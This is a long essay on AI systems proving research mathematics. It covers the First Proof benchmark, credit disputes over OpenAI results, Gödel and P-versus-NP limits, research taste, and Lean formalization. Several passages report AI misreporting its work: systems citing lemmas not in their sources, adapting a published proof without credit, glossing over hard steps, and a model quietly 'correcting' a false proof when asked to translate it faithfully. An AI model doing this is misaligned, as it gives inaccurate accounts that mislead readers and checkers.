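The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could take part, entrants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much people had helped. When the organizers tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think themselves, the models produced confidently presented proofs of all ten statements, two of which held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI ran an unreleased model for a week, with experts in the relevant fields involved, and eventually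 estimated that six of its answers were probably right. Mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said in Johnson (2026), *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that AI solved about six to eight problems across all entrants.

For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each system had to rely on publicly available models. It got the ten problems as a file, had 24 hours, and made one attempt at each without further contact. Thirty specialists then refereed the anonymized answers much as they would for a journal, with two or three reading each one. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or if its errors were so easy to fix that the correction would need no review. The entrants were ChatGPT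 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses: ProofCouncil, mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and one each from UCLA and Princeton.

The third round, in October, had five entrants and a new scoring rule. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) says that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and that an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Because a wrong answer could score below zero, submitting nothing could be better than submitting a doubtful answer. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing on five problems.

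| System | Correct in June | Correct in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's public model, no harness | 5 | 7 |
| MerLean | not entered | 4 |
| Siege | not entered | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight model) | not entered | 0 |
| Solved by at least one system | 7 | 10 |

First Proof (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 to run in October, compared with $36 for OpenAI's plain model. The harness's two extra correct answers therefore cost about $926 each, while the plain model's seven cost about $5 each. The problems differ from round to round, so the totals are only a rough guide to progress, but both systems improved on their June results at much lower cost.

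The failures in June are more informative about how these systems work than the totals are. One problem was about how likely a weighted sum of coin flips is to reach its average. The contributors' main idea was to connect it to a conjecture from another area that was almost 40 years old and partly proved. No system made that connection. ProofCouncil came closest. It worked out a criterion that was a version of the conjecture but didn't recognize it, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled many more cases. It did prove one family of cases in a way that seems to be new. UCLA's system and ChatGPT both relied on lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited, and referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's.

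Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems often explained routine steps meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". A weak argument is hard to spot in such a proof because most of what the referee reads is correct. Three of the four systems solved the problem closest to theoretical computer science, which was from computability theory, while the fourth tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

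First Proof tests only the proving stage of research. Every problem is precisely stated, and the organizers already know that it has a short proof, of at most eight pages in June and twelve in October. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Known methods and the permanent

A result can be new in three senses. A *new combination* puts known ideas together in a way nobody had tried. A *new technique* is a reusable method that was not already in the literature. A *new theory* is a set of definitions and questions that reorganizes part of a subject, as NP-completeness did.

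GPT-5's step in the QMA paper was at most a new combination of existing ideas. People have sometimes credited AI for work that was less original than that. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

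OpenAI's August lower bound for the permanent is more contentious. When Aaronson called it exciting, two specialists writing under pseudonyms objected in the blog's comments. One of them, Robert, explained that a method Baur and Strassen published in the 1980s already gives lower bounds of about N log N for some polynomials in N variables. The permanent of an n × n grid has N = n² variables, so OpenAI's bound is only N log log N. For a grid with 1,000 rows, ignoring constants, that is about 4 operations per variable, compared with 20 for the older bound. Robert thought any specialist trying to prove a bound for the permanent would have tried Baur and Strassen's method first and probably got a similar bound. He was also sorry that a good project for a student had gone to a company.

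The other critic, Tuque Offsets, agreed that the techniques were classical but thought adapting them to the permanent took real work. The critic also doubted the proof could help prove VP ≠ VNP, because the same argument applies to polynomials that are easy to compute.

Aaronson replied that if the result really was just an application of Baur and Strassen's method, it was strange that the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck at n² for decades. Robert answered that the well-known research programme Aaronson had mentioned uses a different measure of difficulty, the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent, so perhaps few people had tried to prove this particular bound. None of them disputes that the methods were old, but they disagree about whether the old bound had survived because it was hard to improve or because nobody had bothered to try, and the proof cannot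 settle that.

Tuque Offsets's doubt about VP ≠ VNP seems justified so far. On a first reading of the November proofs, Aaronson saw a highly nontrivial way of compressing circuits, followed by diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Turing used diagonalization in 1936, so even a proof of a conjecture that had stood for 47 years can end with one of the field's oldest methods. The compression step, however, may well be new.

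### Complaints about missing credit

If a paper leaves out a citation, people's contribution to the result looks smaller than it was. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints of this kind about two of OpenAI's August results. One result improves the limit on how tightly balls can pack in spaces of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator. Miller said that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, and called this a sign of research misconduct.

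The other shows that not every group (a kind of algebraic system) can be closely approximated by simpler, finite ones. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues traced its key step to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but blamed the company's publicity for saying that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary", which fairly describes a good new combination of existing ideas.

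OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper that week. This did not address Miller's complaint, which was about credit. Critics of the paper on the permanent also complained about credit. Tuque Offsets said that that paper explained classical techniques at length without proper credit, and acknowledged only after about eleven sections that stronger bounds exist for other polynomials.

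First Proof suggests that the models themselves are partly responsible, because no company edited their answers in that test. One of the June problems was a variant of a question about paper Möbius strips that Richard Schwartz had answered after working on it on and off for about four years. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike the original would be wildly impressive. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil's answer followed the proof line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. UCLA's answer used the same labels and cited two older papers but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT's answer cited Schwartz, but only as background to a different part of the argument.

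Citation had improved by October. First Proof's referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of those from ProofCouncil, a harness that used the same model. A harness can therefore fix part of the problem, but it cannot help with unpublished work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement led to a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools on unfinished work.

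### New techniques, but no new theory yet

The best evidence for a new technique is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Such proofs usually need a code that writes each colour as a long string of bits, so that a test can judge whether the string is genuine by reading very few of them. Specialists already had several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and knew these codes well, wrote to Aaronson on the night of the release that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by an elaborate recursive construction.

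This was one reader's first impression. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant or confusing. A precursor to the code may still turn up in the literature, as happened with the August results. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. But she was well placed to recognize a known method, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the originality of an AI that had reached the result before her.

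Other results may also contain new ideas. Aaronson says the October algorithm for matrix multiplication takes a completely different approach from the line of work that had held the record. In First Proof's June round, one system answered a question about randomly disturbed equations with a method that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. Both may turn out to be clever combinations of known ideas, since an approach that differs from the previous one may still be in the literature. A stricter test is whether people or other AI systems go on to use the method for something else, but most of these proofs are only weeks old, so it is too early to apply it.

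AI has not produced a new theory in any of the documented cases. This is weak evidence that it cannot, because nearly all of the systems were asked to settle a question that someone else had already stated, which gave them no occasion to propose a different one. It also takes time to tell whether a new theory is valuable. Cook's paper became the start of a theory only after Karp and others had built on it.

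## Do logic and complexity theory set limits on AI provers?

Logic and complexity theory set limits on AI provers, but the same limits apply to people. No consistent formal system proves every truth about whole numbers, no efficient method finds every short proof unless P equals NP, and several familiar kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP. Some thinkers have nevertheless argued from the first limit that human minds can do something no machine can.

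### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. Lean uses one. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent systems that include basic arithmetic, meaning the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives rough versions of both:

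- *First theorem*: the system's language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
- *Second theorem*: the system cannot prove its own consistency.

For the first theorem, Gödel showed how to write, for any such system F, a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F could establish this by checking its own proof, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. (It takes a further argument to show that F cannot disprove G either.)

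Another system may still prove G, if only by adopting it as an axiom. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, always come back down to 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the standard axioms for whole numbers are too weak to prove this. Goodstein had used stronger axioms, and an AI system can use them too. The usual axioms of set theory are enough for all ordinary mathematics.

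*Undecidability* is a related limit. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Since 1970 mathematicians have also known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has integer solutions. Individual equations can still be settled. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four integer solutions and x² + y² = 3 has none.

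These theorems rule out a method that always gives the right answer. They don't rule out an AI prover that sometimes gives up, as mathematicians do. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of every provable statement, although it will run forever on the others. So with enough time, a machine can prove anything a person can prove in a given formal system.

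### The Lucas–Penrose argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's first theorem shows that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's version, which has four steps:

1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
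2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's sentence G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The person is therefore not equivalent to that machine, whichever machine it is.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a different machine with a new sentence of its own.

Most critics reject the third step. Gödel's proof shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent. People are confident that familiar systems are consistent, but Lucas's argument requires them to know this for every consistent system.

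Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* explains that someone who could always recognize whether a formal system is consistent could also tell whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The argument adds to basic arithmetic the axiom that a given equation has no such solutions. If the equation does have one, arithmetic can confirm it by calculation, so the new system contradicts itself. If it has none, the system is consistent. No algorithm can always tell whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and there is no sign that mathematicians can.

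People cannot take their own consistency for granted either. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted a system that turned out to be contradictory. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that if people are allowed occasional mistakes, computers should be too, and Gödel's theorem then no longer applies. A reasoning model makes mistakes and corrects some of them, so the statements it asserts need not be the theorems of any consistent system.

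The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested another possibility, that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Raatikainen adds that some formal system may prove everything people could ever prove, yet be too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. Gödel was more careful than Lucas, concluding in a 1951 lecture only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are equations that people can never settle. He believed the first, but accepted that the theorems do not establish it.

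The argument would matter little to research even if it were sound. Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect, recognizing that machine's G as true. These sentences are extremely complicated when written out and have no other interest. AI would technically fall short of the task threshold, but nobody would pay a person to recognize such sentences as true.

### How hard is it to find a short proof?

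Since a machine can find any proof eventually, the practical limit is time. The proof-search problem is to decide, given a statement and a number n, whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. It is in NP because a program can check a proposed proof line by line in time polynomial in n.

Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is also NP-hard, because 3-SAT reduces to it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of three-part conditions, which can be turned into the statement "some choice of true and false values satisfies them all". If the statement is true, it has a short proof that gives the values and checks each condition. If it is false, the system can refute it by going through every case, so a consistent system has no proof of it at any length. 3-SAT can therefore be solved by checking whether the statement has a proof within a suitable length, which is polynomial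 in the size of the list.

Blind search is hopeless even for short proofs. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings of 1,000 symbols. Restrepo cites 10⁵⁴ operations a second for the world's eventual computing power. At that rate, checking them all would take more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ years, even if each string took only one operation.

Faster computers barely help a blind search for proofs. If each position in a proof can hold any of 100 symbols, a million times as much computing lets the search cover proofs only three symbols longer, since 100³ is a million. If a prover could narrow the choice at each step to two plausible options, the same extra computing would cover about 20 more steps. An AI system's advantage in proof search must therefore come mainly from choosing steps well, as a mathematician's does, and speed is useful only once there are few options at each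 step.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, raised this problem about 15 years before Cook's paper on NP-completeness. He defined φ(n) as the number of steps a machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols, and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". He reasoned that if the machine found no proof for a very large n, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

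Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. He could obtain only a lower bound proportional to n, which Buss later proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (1995). He also knew of other problems that can be solved without trying every case. Most theorists now expect φ(n) to grow faster, because growth this slow would imply that P equals NP.

Von Neumann had cancer when Gödel wrote to him and died the following year. The letter came to light only in 1988, according to Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006). Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

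### Atserias and Müller's theorem

A researcher would usually be happy with a proof somewhat longer than the shortest one. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) showed that finding such a proof is still NP-hard, even in resolution, a very simple proof system.

Resolution has essentially one rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not-x". For example, "x or y" and "not-x or y" together give "y". Combining that with "not-y" leaves an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy, so the three original conditions cannot all hold. Such a derivation is called a *refutation*. Most modern satisfiability programs are based on Resolution.

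An algorithm *automates* Resolution if it finds a refutation in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the list of conditions and s is the length of its shortest refutation. The algorithm may take longer when every refutation is long, and its own refutation need not be the shortest. Atserias and Müller proved that no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Their reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a new list of conditions, of size r, with one of two properties:

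- If the original formula has a solution, the new list has a refutation of fewer than rᶜ lines, with c close to 1.
- If it has no solution, any refutation of the new list needs more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines, with d close to 2.

For a list of size 10,000, with c as 1 and d as 2, the two lengths are about 10,000 lines and about 10³⁰ lines. An algorithm that automated Resolution would finish quickly only in the first case, so it would solve 3-SAT.

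The new list encodes, roughly, the claim that the original formula has a short refutation. If the original has a solution, the claim is false and easy to refute, because the solution must make each line of the supposed refutation true in turn but cannot make the empty condition at the end true. If the original has no solution, refuting the claim would mean proving a lower bound on the length of the original's refutations, and Resolution is very bad at proving such bounds. Atserias and Müller could not prove this last point for the most direct encoding, so they used a harder version of it.

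Earlier evidence relied on stronger assumptions. One result assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Atserias and Müller's main theorem assumes only P ≠ NP.

### Does P ≠ NP give people an advantage?

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can efficiently find short proofs in every case. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, noted that this limit does not establish a difference between people and machines, because it would plausibly apply to brains as well. It would give human mathematicians an advantage only if they could reliably solve NP-complete problems that computers cannot, and in practice people give large satisfiability problems to computers. Aaronson also pointed out that machines could surpass people without solving every case, if their imperfect methods were better than people's.

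Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to how hard a particular theorem is to prove. P ≠ NP would mean that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but not that it fails on the ones researchers care about. It wouldn't determine how long it takes to find a particular million-symbol proof. Researchers choose conjectures that resemble things they already understand, which gives a prover patterns to exploit. As Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog in December 2026, P ≠ NP could be true while satisfiability programs and neural networks work well on the problems people actually have.

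Aaronson gave two reasons not to rely on this too much. Cryptographers deliberately create problems on which practical methods fail, and people's experience of success is biased because they rarely attempt searches that look hopeless. The second point applies to mathematics, where nobody would try to settle a famous conjecture by searching blindly for a formal proof. The first is less relevant because nobody designs conjectures to be hard to prove, although many attempts to settle the old ones have failed.

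The results of 2026 suggest that AI can settle major open problems without a method that finds proofs efficiently in every case. In 2017 Aaronson explained that if P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could settle the other Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, by searching for formal proofs. AI has since settled two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, without such an algorithm.

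The practical limits may even favour machines. If some theorems have only very long proofs, people will reach their limit before machines do. Computational Complexity mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. No person could check that by hand, though a good prose version might be far shorter.

All of this hardness depends on P ≠ NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

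### Barriers to proving P ≠ NP

Theorists have also proved that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle P versus NP. These results, called *barriers*, help explain why the problem is hard, and they apply to AI provers as well as to people.

The *relativization barrier*, from 1975, uses *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions in a single step, like the one in Cook's definition of reducibility. A proof *relativizes* if it still works when every machine in it can consult the same oracle. Many proofs by diagonalization relativize because they involve running programs without analyzing how those programs work.

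Whether P equals NP depends on the oracle. If the oracle answers every question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, ordinary machines can do everything that guessing machines can, so the two classes are equal. Another oracle contains, for each n, a list of 2ⁿ entries in which at most one is marked. To find out whether any entry is marked, a guessing machine can guess the position of the marked entry and check it with one question, while an ordinary machine may have to check almost every entry, so the two classes differ. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also have to work with the first oracle, where P = NP, so no such proof exists. The second oracle rules out a relativizing proof that P = NP in the same way.

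A theorem can be true even if the barrier rules out some methods of proving it. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle result discouraged work on interactive proofs, but Shamir's theorem about them was still true, and its proof avoids the barrier by rewriting computations as polynomials. Combining this technique with diagonalization is not enough to settle P versus NP, because of a later barrier called *algebrization*.

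The *natural proofs* barrier concerns lower bounds for circuits. Many such proofs identify a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- Most functions have the property.
- A program can test for it efficiently, given a table of the function's values.
- No function that a small circuit can compute has it.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a property like this would break much of cryptography. Cryptographers use *pseudorandom functions*, which small circuits can compute but which look random to any efficient test. Most truly random functions would have the property and pseudorandom ones would not, so testing for it would tell them apart. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no proof of this kind can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits. Aaronson thinks the proofs of VP ≠ VNP should avoid this barrier because they end with diagonalization, which can single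 out one hard function without finding a property that most functions share.

An AI system that tries to prove P ≠ NP by recombining published methods will meet the same barriers that people have. It can also save time by using these barriers to reject attempts, since any attempted proof that would work unchanged with every oracle must contain a mistake. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime from people or AI, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

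A barrier theorem is much stronger evidence that known techniques cannot solve a problem than years of failed AI attempts would be. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, thinks that even ten years without an AI solution would probably not show this, because AI may not have tried every connection between areas of mathematics, and companies may stop working on such problems.

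### What would a limit on AI alone look like?

Gödel's theorems guarantee that no AI system can answer every mathematical question, so there will always be problems left to work on. They do not show that people can solve the problems that AI cannot.

A limit that applied to AI but not to people would have to concern efficiency. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains why by imagining a table that lists every possible conversation up to some enormous length, along with what a particular person would say next. The table would be too big for the universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to imitate that person. The same argument applies to everything a mathematician could write in a lifetime. Ruling out a machine mathematician would therefore require a proof that every program able to do the work needs impossible amounts of time or memory.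 Nobody has proved this, and the results of 2026 are strong evidence that it is false for the work of finding proofs.

Gödel's letter made an exception for formulating axioms, because the machine he imagined was given a system and a question. But none of these theorems shows that a machine could not also choose the system and the question.

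## Could AI also choose the questions, make the definitions and explain the results?

AI systems can already do some of this work, but they are still much better at proving theorems. That weakness is a reason for people to keep the work only until somebody trains a better model. People may also keep a task because they want a person to do it, however good AI becomes. Most tests of how well AI chooses questions come from machine learning and AI safety, so they are only a rough guide to theoretical computer science.

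### Research taste

*Research taste* is the ability to judge, before doing the work, which questions are worth asking and which approaches are likely to succeed. In Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao counted about a dozen components of research, including finding a fruitful problem. The usual argument that people will keep choosing the questions is that nothing checks a choice of question the way Lean checks a proof. It can take decades to learn whether a question was good, and people who ask good questions often can't explain how they do it.

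One reply is that the record of past research already contains the feedback. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. They trained a model to guess which one from the titles and abstracts, rewarding right guesses just as training rewards right answers to mathematics problems. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time in mathematics. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would score only about 25%. It did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

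The team then used this judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. It wrote several proposals at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. After training, the model's ideas beat those of its untrained version about four times in five, but three other AI models picked the winners, and nobody tried the ideas out.

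Predicting citations is also easier than choosing a question. An abstract that states a theorem shows that the question had an answer and that somebody could find it, which a researcher doesn't know at the start. And as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some papers with great potential attract few citations at first.

Experts could supply a better signal if they agreed with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion in pairs and excluding weakly held opinions raised this to 68%. Excluding close calls as well left 92 pairs of proposals with about 77% agreement. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these. The margin of error was about ten points, so almost none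 of the models clearly did better than guessing.

Even on these selected pairs, the experts disagreed nearly a quarter of the time, so some of what researchers call taste may be personal preference. Where experts don't share a standard, a model can't learn one from them, but lacking one doesn't put it at a disadvantage to them.

Models also seem to be poor at the narrower task of judging whether a proposed method makes sense. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. According to a summary in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models rated unsound ideas as sound.

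Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers people published in 2026. They used how closely the 2026 papers matched each other as the baseline, because even two researchers in the same area rarely have the same idea. The proposals reached only 18% of that baseline. They shared problems and motives with human papers far more often than they shared approaches or plans.

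An idea that no human had may still be good, so eleven reviewers also scored 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success, the proposals 50, and the proposals that resembled no human paper 47. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the proposals, because ideas that fail seldom become papers. Most of the models were also small or cheap. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched people's most often but got the lowest ratings, so resembling human research is a poor measure of quality.

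Theoretical computer science may suit AI better than these fields do. The agents' main weakness was finding an approach that would work, and in this field a prover can try an approach to see whether it works. Choosing problems well also matters less when each attempt takes little effort. Someone who can seriously attempt perhaps 50 problems in a career has to pick them carefully, whereas OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 for the October release. But somebody had to state those problems, and somebody now has to decide which of the 372 families of results to read first.

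A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post from December 2025, suggested a more direct test, in which a model whose training ended before some result is asked how it would attack the problem and its answer is compared with what eventually worked. The proofs of autumn 2026 would supply plenty of material for such a test in theoretical computer science, and human experts who had not yet read them could take it too.

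### What a good definition achieves

Differential privacy is a good example of how useful a definition can be. Hospitals and census offices want to publish statistics without exposing anyone. They used to rely on removing names. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney showed that this wasn't enough, by matching "anonymous" hospital data with a voter list to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts.

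No useful publication can meet one obvious definition of privacy, which is that nobody should learn anything about a person from the data that they could not have learned without it. For example, if a study finds that smoking causes cancer, everyone learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part in the study.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a different standard, which limits what anyone can learn *because* a person's record is in the data. A method M that uses randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

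Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whatever any one record contains.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person has taken drugs, but if 40% of people say yes, about 30% have taken them.

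Stanley Warner had published a close relative of this survey in 1965, and the new definition made it possible to say exactly how much privacy such a survey gives. The definition also led to theorems. One is that if an agency publishes two sets of statistics, their values of ε at worst add up, so the agency can set a total privacy budget. Another is that nothing anyone later does with the published numbers can weaken the guarantee. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

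Many mathematicians expect people to keep this kind of work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several of those interviewed at a congress in July 2026 thought AI would not be good at *theory-building*, coming up with new definitions and frameworks. Yu Deng, a new Fields medallist, predicted that people would supply the theories and AI the technical details, and that people would keep widening what they count as a technical detail. Jacob Tsimerman, another new medallist, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, replied that people had made the same prediction about contest problems and then about research. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will never do something, but it does not show that definitions will be as easy for AI as proofs were.

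The main obstacle is that it takes so long to tell whether a definition is good. Patel gives an extreme case from astronomy. Copernicus's model, in which the planets moved in circles around the sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model. A system trained to reward accurate predictions would have rated Ptolemy's model higher.

Strong provers could shorten part of the wait, which was about five years for interactive proofs. An AI system could propose a definition and have a prover check within hours whether anything satisfies it, whether it is equivalent to an older definition, and whether its guarantees still hold after repeated use. A prover might well have shown that the obvious definition of privacy is impossible to meet. It would have been less help in choosing to focus on the harm a person suffers by taking part, because that choice is a judgment about what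 people want from privacy.

AI systems already make definitions inside their proofs. In the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, the model had to define a strange new code exactly before it could prove anything about it. But a definition becomes comparable to differential privacy only when other people use it for their own purposes, and they have had little time to do that with the code, which OpenAI published in October.

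### Can people read the proofs?

The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson published the messages that Dana Moshkovitz had sent while trying to read the Unique Games paper. She compared it to the work of someone on psychedelic drugs. The paper relied on earlier results without explaining how they could apply when other theorems seemed to rule that out. Basic facts that a reader needs about the new code were hard to find, including the *completeness* of its test (how reliably the test accepts a genuine codeword) and the test's *soundness* (what can be inferred about a string that the test accepts). Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for both, and it pieced them together from claims throughout the paper.

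Bad writing was therefore part of the reason the paper was hard to read, and AI could also help with that. Claude wrote a better version when Fortnow asked for one, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same before publishing. Other evidence suggests that writing is one of AI's smaller problems. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers gave AI proposals 58 out of 100 for presentation and human papers 62.5, a much smaller gap than for expected success. One cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 75 for presentation.

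AI can also tailor an explanation to one reader, which a textbook cannot. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that using a tool from an unfamiliar area once meant reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. AI now points him to the relevant results, and he finds them easier to study because he knows why he needs them.

The argument for keeping people involved is that a fluent explanation may be wrong. Claude's version of the Unique Games proof is newly written, and the Lean check doesn't cover it or OpenAI's paper. First Proof's referees found that AI systems tend to pass quickly over the hardest step, which readers most need explained. Gasarch expects that people will understand the proofs, repair them if necessary and write enlightening versions, but that this will take time.

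Explanation still looks like the easiest of these tasks for AI to take over. There is no automatic test of whether an explanation is good, but researchers can find out within hours or days whether it has worked, by seeing whether readers can answer questions about the proof or adapt it to a slightly different problem. Judging a definition can take years.

### When Lean checks the wrong thing

Lean can fail to check what a reader wants because the formal statement can differ from the intended theorem, or the formal proof can differ from the written one. A mismatch in the statement is more serious, because the intended theorem may be false even if Lean accepts the proof.

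A wrong statement can be hard to notice because Lean requires every expression to have a value. For example, Lean's usual function for finding the smallest whole number with some property returns 0 when no number has that property. Suppose a formalization defines an algorithm's running time as the smallest T such that it always stops within T steps on inputs of length n. If the algorithm runs forever on one of those inputs, no such T exists, so its running time is defined as 0. Lean would then correctly accept a theorem that the algorithm is as fast as possible, even though it doesn't always finish.

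*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a large failure of this kind. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked at the result, could not find a single accurate statement in one book, although Meta had reported that 56% of its target statements were done. Another user found that the algebraic geometry the AI had proved was exactly what Lean's library already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful, so those systems had failed too.

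Their main complaint is about the written proofs. They accept that Lean shows OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, but deny that it shows the accompanying paper's argument is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) calls the missing property *faithfulness*, meaning that the formal proof keeps the content and organization of the informal reasoning.

They demonstrate the problem with a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The team wrote a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

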